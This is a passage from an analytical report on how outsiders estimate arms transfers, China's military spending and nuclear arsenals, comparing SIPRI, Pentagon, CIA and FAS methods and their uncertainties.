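The American lead and the collapse in Russian exports are too large for any plausible error to explain. But China would rank above Germany if SIPRI had missed just 2 percent of China's exports, and China gives the UN Register only the number of items in each category.

Ukraine's share of world arms imports rose from 0.1 to 9.7 percent, making it the largest importer, followed by India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Pakistan. China's imports fell by 72 percent, mainly because it now makes more of its own weapons. The database covers transfers between countries, not domestic production, so a reader who looked only at China's imports might wrongly conclude that it was disarming.

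Ukraine's figures also depend on a counting rule. In 2025 at least 25 countries agreed to buy American weapons for Ukraine, and SIPRI counts these weapons as American exports to Ukraine, whoever pays. This makes sense for a measure of where weapons come from, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which governments were bearing the cost of the war.

George and colleagues disclose which of their estimates are weakest. They write that the United States became notably more secretive about its arms exports to Ukraine in 2025, which made those exports hard to estimate reliably. Algeria's imports appear to have dropped by 78 percent, which put it just behind its rival Morocco. But Algeria often hides what it buys, and several unconfirmed reports describe deals with Russia, so SIPRI's estimate may be too low. Open sources can't settle which of the two countries imported more, though the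 ranking matters to both.

### Who decides what a fighter is worth?

The most serious criticism of the TIV is that it depends on SIPRI's judgement. The method page lists the characteristics that SIPRI compares but not their weights, and it doesn't name the core weapons. An outsider can check SIPRI's arithmetic but can't work out why SIPRI values an F-15 at 75 million and a Rafale at 55 million.

The World Peace Foundation's *Just how big is the international arms trade?* calls SIPRI's database the most widely cited source on the arms trade, and accepts that SIPRI needs its own unit because the financial data are "so bad". It says that SIPRI bases the values of American weapons on their production costs and gives other countries' weapons the value of the nearest American equivalent. Under this method, it says, SIPRI assigned Russia's Su-30MK fighter the same value as the American F-35. Many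 air forces would dispute that, because the F-35 is a stealth aircraft and the Su-30MK is not. If they are right, SIPRI overstates Russian exports relative to American ones.

The value SIPRI assigns to one type of weapon can substantially change a country's export total. In 2019–23 the United States delivered 249 F-35s to other countries, which made up 24 percent of American arms exports by SIPRI's measure. If SIPRI had valued the F-35 a quarter lower, total American exports would have been 6 percent smaller. Their growth from the previous five-year period could have been as low as 10 percent, instead of the 17 percent SIPRI reported.

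SIPRI replies that consistency matters more than getting each value exactly right, so its main priority is to use the same system every year and apply any change to past years too. This works well as long as countries keep exporting similar weapons. If SIPRI overvalues a tank by a quarter and exports of it double, the tank's TIV total still doubles.

The defence is weaker when countries switch to a new model. Suppose a country exports ten fighters of an old model in one period and ten of a new model in the next. SIPRI correctly values the old model at 40, but values the new one at 75 when it should be 60. The true increase is 50 percent, but SIPRI would report 87.5 percent. This kind of error probably doesn't account for large changes over decades, but it might account for a change of 10 or 15 percent between two periods.

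SIPRI's unit values may also be out of date. If they are still based on 1990 prices, as Kuek Ser's description suggests, they reflect what was cheap and expensive to build at the end of the Cold War. Electronics and drones have changed a lot since then. SIPRI could update the relative costs, but it would then have to recalculate 75 years of data, and some historical rankings would change because of fighters built in the 2020s. Keeping the old values is better for studying long trends, while updating them would be better for comparing countries today.

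The omissions are easier to defend, though some are large. SIPRI leaves out small arms, most ammunition, trucks, artillery below 100 millimetres, repairs, services and technology transfers. Software bought separately isn't on its list of major arms either. A government that gave Ukraine a million ordinary artillery shells would add nothing to its exports as SIPRI measures them. The support contract that made up two-thirds of the price of the American helicopters doesn't count, even though aircraft soon stop flying without maintenance.

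SIPRI tracks only what it terms major conventional weapons because, it explains, there isn't enough public information to track all military equipment. This limit seems reasonable, since rifles are easier to hide than warships, and an estimate of the rifle trade from open sources would mostly reflect how much journalists in each country had investigated it. But the limit also means that the TIV covers only the visible part of the arms trade, and it will miss more as software and services become a larger part of what armies buy.

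Researchers trusted SIPRI's figures because they could trace a total back to individual deliveries and SIPRI applied one method to every country. They had more reason to doubt the rankings of countries with similar totals, which could depend on a value SIPRI had assigned by judgement. Where governments kept their deals secret, as Algeria often did, SIPRI could only warn that its estimate might be too low.

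## Estimates of China's military spending against its official budget

China announced a defence budget of 1.78 trillion yuan, or about $245 billion, for 2025. SIPRI (2026) estimated that it spent $336 billion, and an American senator has put the annual figure at about $700 billion. Much of a military budget goes to wages, fuel and repairs, which leave fewer traces abroad than arms deliveries do. Outsiders therefore have to start from the government's own accounts or estimate what its forces should cost.

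*What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, collects several of the competing estimates, including one from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024), by three researchers linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adjusts for lower Chinese prices and arrives at a higher figure, $471 billion.

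| Source | Year | Estimate | Multiple of the official budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2025 | $245 billion | 1 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | $305–377 billion | 1.32–1.63 |
| SIPRI | 2025 | $336 billion | 1.37 |
| IISS | 2025 | $341 billion | 1.39 |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | $471 billion | 2 |
| Senator Dan Sullivan | Claim made in September 2023 | About $700 billion | 3 |

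The Pentagon gives its latest estimate as a percentage above the official budget. The table converts that percentage to a dollar range using China's 2024 budget of about $231 billion.

The Pentagon's estimates of China's military spending have moved much closer to the official budget. In 2002 the Pentagon thought China might be spending four times what it announced. Its 2024 report estimated that spending was 40 to 90 percent above the announced budget, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China’s Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think*, and a year later the range was 32 to 63 percent. Air Force Times' *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025) reported that the Pentagon still sees a "broad consensus" that the budget omits some defence spending.

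### How SIPRI gets from the budget to its estimate

Unlike the TIV, SIPRI's military spending figures are sums of money, converted into dollars at market exchange rates. SIPRI counts spending on the armed forces, the defence ministry, military space activities and any paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. This includes soldiers' pensions, weapons purchases and military research. SIPRI generally accepts a government's figures until it has convincing information that they are wrong.

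China's official budget leaves out several items that this definition includes. *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (Tian and Su, 2021) examines each item for SIPRI and replaces a method that dated from 1999. The table shows both methods applied to 2019, in billions of yuan.

| Item | Old method | New method | Basis of the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | 1,213 | 1,213 | Published |
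| Extra military research and testing | 173.9 | 172.6 | Assumed share of the central science budget |
| Payments to demobilised and retired soldiers | 112.1 | 139.9 | Published national budget |
| People's Armed Police | 224.6 | 123.6 | Published central and local accounts |
| Coast guard | – | 11.1 | Outside estimate, halved and scaled up |
| Arms imports | 10.0 | 0.5 | Old estimate, being phased out |
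| Extra military construction | 69.4 | 0.1 | Published construction budget |
| Total | 1,803 | 1,660 | |

SIPRI adds 448 billion yuan to the official defence budget, and the Chinese government published nearly 60 percent of that amount elsewhere in its accounts. Together with the defence budget, these published items make up about 89 percent of SIPRI's total. To reject the estimate, the government would mostly have to argue that the armed police and soldiers' pensions are not military spending.

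The research item is the largest addition to the official budget and the least certain. For 2011–14, SIPRI had information on how much of the central government's science budget went to civilian agencies that disclose their spending. It assumes that the rest went to agencies with military or security roles, and that 90 percent of this was for military purposes. It then raises the 2011 amount each year in line with the science budget. If only half of the undisclosed money was military, the item for 2019 would drop from 173 to 96 billion yuan, which would reduce the overall estimate by less than 5 percent.

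The coast guard estimate involves even more guesswork. Other researchers had put the coast guard's budget at an average of 11.2 billion yuan a year in 2011–15. Tian and Su judged from its ships, weapons and activities that about half of this was military, which gave 5.6 billion for 2015. They then increased the amount as the fleet grew, by a stated average of 16 percent a year. Because SIPRI published these steps, a reader can repeat the calculation, which gives 10.1 billion for 2019 instead of their 11.1 billion. The difference is trivial in a total of 1,660 billion.

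Whether to count some of the items with published figures is also a matter of judgement. SIPRI's general definition excludes veterans' benefits and demobilisation costs where it can separate them. For China, Tian and Su include payments to demobilised officers and about 20 billion yuan in living allowances for veterans in townships and rural areas. They argue that a country can't maintain an army without looking after the people who leave it. The same argument could apply to spending by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which SIPRI has historically left out. This inconsistency makes China's spending look slightly larger relative to US spending.

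SIPRI leaves out a few items because it can't price them. It suspects that local governments spend about 3.5 billion yuan on military research, and that arms companies still receive some subsidies for their military work. The bases China has built on reefs in the South China Sea are probably a bigger omission. An online article put the cost of the one on Fiery Cross Reef at 30 billion yuan but gave no source. Even that would be less than 2 percent of a year's military spending, and most of the work is now finished.

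A more important limitation is that SIPRI's estimate changes almost in proportion to the official budget. It was 1.34 times the budget in 2010, 1.37 times in 2019 and about 1.37 times in 2025. If China began to pay for a large new weapons programme from an unidentified account, the estimate would probably not include it.

### What was wrong with the old estimate

SIPRI's previous method came from Shaoguang Wang, who in 1999 identified seven kinds of military spending outside the budget. In 1991–92 China signed contracts for about $2 billion of Russian weapons, when its official military spending averaged around $11 billion a year. Only about a third of that, or $3.6 billion, was for equipment of every kind, including research, repairs and transport. Wang therefore had good reason at the time to suspect that China was paying for some of the imports from another account.

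By 2019, China's equipment budget of around $60 billion could easily cover its arms imports, and the country made nearly all its own weapons. Tian and Su also found weak evidence for a separate import account. Almost every Western publication that mentioned such an account either cited Wang or took its existence for granted. Several institutes' estimates had seemed to confirm each other but relied on the same source.

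The estimate for construction was much further off. Wang had assumed that 5 percent of the government's construction spending was military, based on data for 1949–79. After China stopped publishing the total in 2006, SIPRI raised its estimate each year in line with economic growth. The estimate for 2019 was 69.4 billion yuan, about 700 times the 96 million yuan that Tian and Su found in a finance ministry document. They think the official figure is probably too low, since it may not cover the South China Sea bases, but they would add a few billion yuan at most.

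The largest correction resulted from changes in China. The People's Armed Police used to fight fires, guard forests and mine gold. In 2017 the government began to move these duties elsewhere, and in 2019 the force's spending was 40 percent lower than in 2018. SIPRI concluded that it had been counting spending on firefighters as military spending for three decades, and it reduced the whole series. For 2018, it cut the armed police item from 206 to 123 billion yuan.

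These corrections lowered the 2019 total by 8 percent. The old estimate was too high mainly because it still relied on assumptions from the 1990s that no longer held.

### What a yuan buys

The $336 billion and $700 billion figures differ partly over hidden spending and partly over how to convert yuan into dollars. Banks and importers pay the market exchange rate, which was about 7.2 yuan per dollar in early 2024. But wages are lower and many everyday goods are cheaper in China, so a yuan buys more there than this rate implies.

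Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates convert currencies according to what money buys in each country. The World Bank calculates them from surveys of the prices of similar goods. In the 2017 survey, the rate for the Chinese economy as a whole was 4.2 yuan per dollar, while the market rate was 6.8, so a yuan bought 1.6 times as much in China as its market value in dollars bought in the United States. For machinery and equipment, however, the PPP rate was 9.3, so equipment cost more in China than in the United States. Chinese factories depend on imported machine tools and components, and developing domestic substitutes is expensive.

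Fravel and colleagues report that an American sergeant with up to two years in the rank earns about $2,730 a month and a Chinese counterpart earns about 7,300 yuan. Suppose China pays 1,000 such sergeants for a month and buys one machine that would cost $1 million in the United States. At the World Bank's equipment rate, the machine costs China 9.3 million yuan.

| | Cost in yuan | At the market rate (7.2) | At the economy-wide PPP (4.2) | At each item's own PPP |
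|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sergeants for a month | 7.3 million | $1.0 million | $1.7 million | $2.7 million |
| One machine | 9.3 million | $1.3 million | $2.2 million | $1.0 million |
| Total | 16.6 million | $2.3 million | $4.0 million | $3.7 million |

The United States would pay $3.7 million for the same sergeants and the same machine. The market rate understates China's purchase, mostly because it undervalues the sergeants. The economy-wide PPP rate slightly overstates it, and the overstatement grows as the army buys more machines. With three machines, the PPP rate would value the purchase at $8.4 million, when it would cost $5.7 million in the United States.

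The last column also depends on Chinese and American sergeants being equally skilled. American non-commissioned officers do many jobs that China gives to officers, and they tend to serve longer than their Chinese counterparts. If the Americans' higher pay buys more skill, some of China's apparent cost advantage is a difference in quality.

### $471 billion or $700 billion?

Fravel and colleagues first add off-budget spending to China's official defence budget, much as SIPRI does, and get a total of 2,396 billion yuan for 2024, or $333 billion at the market exchange rate. They then divide the official budget into personnel, operations and equipment, and convert each part at its own rate. The personnel rate combines military pay with consumer prices. The operations rate covers both goods sold at world prices, such as fuel, and goods that are cheaper in China. For equipment they use the World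 Bank's equipment rate, and they convert the additional research spending at the market rate. The result is $471 billion, about 1.4 times the market-rate total.

They also insist that the American total include whatever the Chinese total does, such as veterans and the coast guard. This raises the 2024 US figure from the usual $825 billion to between $1,229 billion and $1,319 billion, depending on how much of the Department of Homeland Security is counted. China's spending is then 36 to 38 percent of America's.

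Supporters of higher estimates have three main arguments. One is that the budget is a political document that deserves little trust. The Heritage Foundation points out that the reports of at least 7.2 percent growth in two consecutive years come from the Communist Party, and cites China's progress in hypersonic missiles as a reason for scepticism. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in 2021 that the Russian and Chinese budgets together exceeded the American one "if all the cards are put on the table".

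The economist Peter Robertson argues that converting China's military spending at market exchange rates understates how many soldiers and how much support China gets for its money. He calculated a separate rate for military labour of 1.2 yuan per dollar. The Economist reported in 2021 that Chinese defence spending had already reached two-thirds of America's.

Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute estimated China's military spending for 2022 at $711 billion after adding uncounted items and adjusting for prices. Eaglen stresses that the United States spreads its budget over several regions, while China can concentrate its own on Asia. This is a good reason for American planners to worry about a smaller Chinese budget, but it does not affect how large that budget is.

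Some of the high estimates fail a check of their arithmetic. At Robertson's rate, the Chinese sergeant's 7,300 yuan would count as about $6,100 a month, more than twice the American's pay. Robertson could answer that conscripts are much cheaper than sergeants, so pay at one rank is a poor guide to the whole army, but that would require a very large gap further down the ranks. Frederico Bartels of the Heritage Foundation concluded in 2020 that China's spending was 87 percent of America's. Fravel and colleagues found that he had removed research spending from the American budget but added extra research spending to the Chinese figure.

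The $700 billion figure is also hard to reach without combining generous assumptions. Converting all of Fravel and colleagues' 2,396 billion yuan at the economy-wide PPP rate gives about $570 billion. Reaching $700 billion at the same rate would take 2,940 billion yuan, 76 percent more than the official budget for 2024. That is within the Pentagon's old range, which went up to 90 percent, but above its current maximum of 63 percent. A newspaper column by the retired admiral James Stavridis attributed the $700 billion figure to American intelligence. If it comes from classified work, outsiders cannot check it.

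The equipment rate is probably the most important weakness in the $471 billion estimate. The World Bank's rate reflects the prices of machinery in general, much of which China imports or builds with imported parts. But China builds its own warships and artillery, and according to Tian and Su it is almost self-sufficient in weapons. It still imports some aircraft engines and other advanced components. If equipment makes up about 41 percent of the budget, as it did in 2017, converting it at the economy-wide rate instead would add about $90 billion to the estimate.

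The treatment of veterans matters even more. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for $369 billion of the American total, and much of that pays for the consequences of past wars. If that is excluded, along with pensions and family support from the Chinese total, China's spending rises from 38 to about 46 percent of America's. Changing the equipment rate as well raises it to about 56 percent. China therefore probably spends between a third and a little over half as much as the United States. To match American spending, it would need much more hidden spending than the Pentagon now suggests.

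Fravel and colleagues also argue that China has fewer modern combat aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than one would expect of a country spending $700 billion a year. This is useful evidence, but a fleet is the product of decades of spending, so a recent surge would take years to show up in the number of ships.

### The CIA's estimates of Soviet spending

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union published a single line for defence in its state budget. In the mid-1970s it was around 17 billion roubles a year and had hardly changed while the Soviet arsenal grew, so Western governments did not take it seriously. The CIA therefore ignored the budget and priced the Soviet armed forces piece by piece, in what it called the building-block method:

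1. Analysts counted divisions, ships, aircraft and missiles, using satellite images and other intelligence.
2. They estimated what it would cost the United States to build, man and operate each of them.
3. They added up these costs to get a total in dollars, which they could compare with American spending.
4. They converted the costs into roubles, using what they knew of Soviet prices, to judge the burden on the Soviet economy.

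In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its rouble estimate of Soviet defence spending, raising it from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent. New information about Soviet prices indicated that the weapons its analysts had already counted cost far more to make than they had assumed. The CIA explained that Soviet arms factories were therefore much less efficient than it had believed. But the revision came out during an American argument over détente, and many people took it as proof of a faster Soviet build-up.

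By the late 1970s, dollar estimates of Soviet military spending were 40 to 50 percent higher than American spending. The economist Franklyn Holzman objected that the gap came partly from pricing Soviet conscripts at American wages, so a pay rise for American soldiers also raised the estimate of Soviet spending. Estimates of China's military spending have the same problem if they price its low-paid personnel at American wages.

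The CIA made another large correction in 1983, when it concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, roughly half the rate it had reported. Purchases of new weapons had barely grown. American policy had relied on the higher rate for several years.

In May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet defence budget was 77.3 billion roubles, almost four times the published figure. This vindicated the CIA's decision to disregard the official number, although the agency thought even the new one was too low. Noel Firth and James Noren, who had worked on the CIA's estimates, largely defended the agency's record in a 1998 history. Other economists argued that the agency had overestimated the size of the Soviet economy and so understated the military burden. Soviet planners set the prices of both tanks and the steel that went into them, so there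 may have been no true cost in roubles.

The CIA had better evidence of the number of Soviet weapons than of their cost, whereas SIPRI has fairly good evidence of what China budgets but cannot tell from its accounts what forces the money has produced. Chinese prices are also more informative than Soviet prices were, because China buys and sells on world markets. The present argument still resembles the 1976 revision, because a change in conversion rates can double a country's apparent spending even when its forces have not grown.

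### What China tells the United Nations

Governments can also report their military spending through the UN Report on Military Expenditures, a voluntary register that the General Assembly set up in 1980. It was meant to lead to cuts in military budgets, and the UN still discusses it under the agenda item "Reduction of military budgets". UNODA (2026) now describes it as a confidence-building measure. States have until 30 April to report on their latest fiscal year, and UNODA puts the reports in a public database.

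A government can choose how much to disclose. The standardised form is a grid, with types of spending down the side and the army, navy, air force and other recipients across the top. It has separate lines for items as specific as armoured vehicles and nuclear warheads. A simplified form has only a few broad categories, and a government can also report just a single total. States without military spending can file a nil return.

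A state can use the detailed form and still give little detail. Australia's return for 2024, printed in the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), lists purchases of 14 billion Australian dollars, all under "other". The lines for aircraft, missiles and ships are blank. The same document records a nil return from Kuwait, although Kuwait has an army and an air force.

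Fewer governments report their military spending to the UN than report to its arms register. UNODA counted 63 spending reports in 2023 and 57 in 2024, although other UN documents give slightly different totals because some reports arrive late. The number rose to 66 in 2025, about a third of the UN's members. By July of that year, 62 governments had reported, including Germany but not the other four of the world's five biggest military spenders, the United States, China, Russia and India.

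China began reporting its military spending to the UN in 2007. It says it reports every year, but according to CSIS the UN has Chinese reports only for fiscal years 2006 to 2008, 2017, 2020 to 2022 and 2024. The 2024 report must have arrived after July 2025, since China was not among the 62 states that had reported by then. The reports are short and divide spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment.

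Analysts need this breakdown, limited as it is, to choose conversion rates. In the reports of the mid-2000s, the three categories had roughly equal shares. By 2024 equipment had reached 42.4 percent, the highest share on record, which suggests that China's advantage from low wages now applies to a smaller part of its budget. But the reports use China's own definition of defence spending, and other governments cannot use them to check the total. The UN does not audit them, and there is no second government involved in the spending that could file a matching report.

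Outside analysts doubted China's official budget because it gave little detail and left out forces and research that most analysts considered military. SIPRI's estimate was more trustworthy because it listed every item it added to the official budget and took most of those figures from the Chinese government's own accounts, though its figure for research was largely guesswork. The largest disagreements were about exchange rates and what to count as American military spending, and a more open Chinese budget would have settled only some of them.

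## Nuclear arsenals: official exchanges and independent estimates

Governments keep most nuclear warheads in guarded stores where outsiders can't see them. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia told each other how many long-range nuclear weapons they had deployed. Most public figures for weapons outside the treaty, including all of China's, are estimates by a few researchers at SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an American non-profit.

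### What Washington and Moscow told each other

The *New START Treaty* limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. A third limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers whether or not they were deployed. The two governments could check each other's figures in several ways:

1. Each government listed its missiles, launchers and bombers in a shared database and gave individual weapons a unique identifier, much like a serial number. It updated the data every six months.
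2. Between updates, it notified the other side of changes. It had 48 hours to report a new missile leaving the factory, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.
3. Each side watched the other by satellite. Both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide weapons from them, although they could still use covers at missile bases.
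4. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at operational bases. At a missile base, the inspectors learned how many warheads each missile was supposed to carry, chose one missile and counted.

The inspectors counted re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. The host could cover them, but only individually, so inspectors could count them without seeing the design. CFE inspectors had learned much more about the bases they visited.

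Suppose Russia had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and American inspectors chose missiles at random. Ten inspections would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile, and 20 inspections an 88 percent chance.

Most of the exchanged data stayed secret. The treaty barred publication of the identifiers, map coordinates and site diagrams unless both sides agreed, but each government could publish data on its own forces. Hans Kristensen, who runs the Federation of American Scientists project that estimates nuclear arsenals, complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that the first joint fact sheet had "just six numbers".

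These six numbers were still enough to follow the reductions. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012) put the United States at 1,737 warheads and Russia at 1,492. By September 2020 they had 1,457 and 1,447, according to the 2020 edition.

### One bomber, one warhead

The treaty total included the number of warheads actually on missiles, but counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. When the treaty was new, New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* pointed out that the United States had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s and 16 B-2s. With up to 20 cruise missiles on each B-52 and 16 bombs on each B-2, these bombers could have carried 1,136 weapons while counting as 60 warheads.

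The difference was smaller in practice because the United States keeps only about 300 weapons at its bomber bases. The figures below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. The first row applies the treaty's rule to the chapter's estimates, and each of the last three rows adds to the row above it.

| What the total includes | US warheads, January 2026 |
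|---|---|
| Warheads on missiles, plus one for each of about 50 deployed bombers | 1,420 |
| Warheads on missiles, plus all weapons at American bomber bases | 1,670 |
| Plus about 100 short-range bombs in Europe | 1,770 |
| Plus warheads in storage | 3,700 |
| Plus retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 5,042 |

The bomber rule left about 250 weapons, or 15 percent of the deployed long-range force, out of the treaty count. The count excluded far more warheads because the treaty didn't limit stored, short-range or retired ones. The treaty total was 28 percent of the American inventory.

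The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called the bomber rule "fake" and objected that a country could use the spare room under the limit to put more warheads on fast missiles. The Arms Control Association explained that negotiators chose the rule because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so counting actual loads would have given a total of about zero. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that satellites could track Russian bombers but not the warheads stored at their bases.

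A more accurate rule would probably have required letting inspectors into the storage bunkers. American and Russian officials knew what the actual rule left out, so it mainly misled people who thought 1,550 was the size of an arsenal.

### The suspension and the end of the treaty

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. On 31 January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing them. Three weeks later President Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation, and by March it had stopped sending notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The United States withheld its own data in response. In the last exchange, with figures for September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420.

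The treaty allowed an extension of no more than five years, which the two governments used in 2021. They needed a new agreement by February 2026 and did not reach one. Russia offered to observe the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it received no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Even if the United States had accepted, the promise would not in itself have brought back the inspectors.

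Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In August, a source told the newspaper that Washington and Moscow were holding no dialogue. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. The United States and Russia do not appear to have exchanged figures on their arsenals since the treaty expired.

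### How outsiders estimate an arsenal

Only the United States, Britain and France have ever declared the size of their stockpiles, according to SIPRI. For the other six nuclear-armed states, researchers have to work from indirect evidence. They usually count launchers, decide which have a nuclear role, and assume how many warheads each carries.

Satellite images are most useful for the first step. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes a missile base at Zhangye in north-western China with two new garages. Each has bays for 12 vehicles, so the base can hold 24 mobile launchers. Chinese missile bases increasingly follow standard layouts, which makes new ones easier to recognise. The researchers publish the coordinates in a list, *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026*, so anyone with access to satellite images can look for the garages.

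Researchers can't tell from a garage whether the missiles inside are nuclear, so they use military parades, budget documents, official statements, leaks, and private conversations with officials that readers can't check.

Estimates of plutonium and highly enriched uranium provide an upper limit on how many warheads a state could have built. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for around 1,000 warheads with 2.9 kilograms of plutonium each. But states keep some material in reserve, and warhead designs differ. People who assumed that Israel had turned all its material into weapons often estimated that it had 200 to 400 warheads, whereas SIPRI estimates 90. North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled about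 60.

### The silo fields in the Chinese desert

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California, found a large construction site in commercial satellite images of the desert near Yumen. Shelters over the individual building sites resembled those China had used when building silos at a training area. Matt Korda of FAS found a second such site near Hami in July, and Roderick Lee of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute identified a third in August.

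China had begun building the three fields in 2020. Kristensen and colleagues count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The silos are about three kilometres apart, and at Yumen and Hami they form an almost perfect triangular grid. Construction like this would be hard to hide from anyone who knew where to look.

The State Department called the build-up concerning. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said the public had discovered what the command had been warning about all along. Some Chinese commentators claimed the sites were a wind farm. The Chinese government has never denied building the fields and has barely acknowledged them.

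The discovery made it much easier for people who distrusted American intelligence to believe that China was expanding its nuclear forces, because they could buy the images themselves. But the images showed silos under construction, and a country can build more silos than it has missiles. The Pentagon said in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several companies and found no sign of widespread loading, but commercial satellites could have missed it, so the Pentagon may still be right.

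In spring 2024, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for anyone to load a missile underneath. American intelligence had reported that corruption had left China with silo lids that didn't work properly. The researchers concluded that workers were probably repairing the lids, an inference the researchers could hardly have made from the images alone.

### The estimate for China, line by line

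The latest edition puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads, compared with 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* shows how they reach the total.

| Weapon | Launchers | Assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 medium-distance missiles | 300 | A third have one nuclear warhead each | 100 |
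| DF-5A and DF-5C, older silos and their successors | 11 | One each | 11 |
| DF-5B, in silos | 12 | Five each | 60 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG, on vehicles | 104 | One each | 104 |
| DF-31B, in the new silo fields | 320 | China has made about half the warheads it will need | 150 |
| DF-41, on vehicles | 28 | Three each | 84 |
| JL-3, on six submarines | 72 | One each | 72 |
| H-6N bombers | 20 | One each, on average | 20 |
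| Warheads for weapons not yet in service | – | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | | 620 |

Changing an assumption can alter the estimate of China's warheads more than miscounting a base would. The total would rise by 50 if half rather than a third of the DF-26 launchers had a nuclear role, and fall by 56 if the DF-41 carried one warhead instead of three. The new silos add the most uncertainty, since the total would be 470 if China had made no warheads for them and 790 if it had made one for each.

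Kristensen and colleagues say they can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of just over 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They have seen the silos, but not the warheads or any widespread loading of missiles. The Pentagon's total therefore appears to have influenced their entry for the silos, which makes up almost a quarter of their estimate. The agreement between their 620 and the Pentagon's "low 600s" is weak evidence that either number is right.

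Other rows also rely on information from the US government. The Pentagon lists 300 DF-26 launchers, though the researchers note that this may include launchers for unfinished bases. A US admiral was the first to report that China had replaced its older submarine missiles with the JL-3.

The researchers don't accept every American claim. In 2023 the head of US Strategic Command suggested that China's DF-31A missile could carry several warheads, but the researchers still assign it one. In 2020 SIPRI put China's stockpile at 320 warheads, while the Pentagon's first published estimate was in the low 200s. The researchers' own estimates have also changed a lot. In the mid-2000s the Federation of American Scientists reported that China had about 200 warheads, half as many as analysts had previously thought.

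Some critics think the current estimates are too cautious. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that FAS and others have considerably underestimated China's warhead technology. It relies on a 2026 book by Hui Zhang, a Chinese-born researcher at Harvard. Lighter warheads would let China put more on each missile. Putting two on each DF-31A and DF-31AG would add 104 warheads to the total, if China had made the extra warheads and accepted a shorter range.

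### How close the estimates came

The United States has declassified the size of its nuclear stockpile several times, so outsiders can compare the official figures with estimates published beforehand. The stockpile includes deployed and stored warheads but not retired ones.

| Official figure | Date announced | Independent estimate | Previous official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,113 (September 2009) | May 2010 | 5,200 | None for recent decades |
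| 3,750 (September 2020) | October 2021 | 3,800 | 3,822 (September 2017) |
| 3,748 (September 2023) | July 2024 | 3,708 | 3,750 (September 2020) |

All three estimates were within 2 percent of the announced figure. The first is the most impressive, because Kristensen and his co-author Robert Norris had no recent official total to start from. Part of the difference of 87 warheads may reflect a real change, since their estimate was for a date some months earlier and the stockpile was shrinking.

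The later two comparisons are much less demanding. Repeating the 2017 figure would have missed the 2020 figure by 72 warheads, only slightly more than the experts did. For 2023, repeating the previous official figure would have missed by two, while the experts missed by 40.

The researchers' estimates of retired warheads were less accurate. SIPRI lowered its estimate of the total American inventory by 250 warheads, from 5,800 at the start of 2020 to 5,550 a year later. The government then disclosed that it had dismantled only 184 warheads in 2020. The periods may not match exactly, but Kristensen and Korda acknowledge that the dismantlement figures for 2018 to 2020 were far lower than people had assumed.

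Britain's case is a warning against relying on official promises. In 2010 its government said it had no more than 225 warheads and would reduce the stockpile to 180 or fewer. SIPRI's estimate for 2020 was 215, presumably because it expected the reduction to be under way. SIPRI returned to 225 a year later and now thinks the stockpile probably never shrank. In 2021 the government raised the ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile and deployed warheads.

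The 2 percent error can't be applied to China. The United States publishes budgets, weapon descriptions and old stockpile figures, but China has never declared a total, and outsiders can't measure the error in their estimates until it does. Kristensen and colleagues have less confidence in their Chinese figures than in those for the United States, Britain, France and Russia, but more than in those for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

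### What outsiders lost with New START

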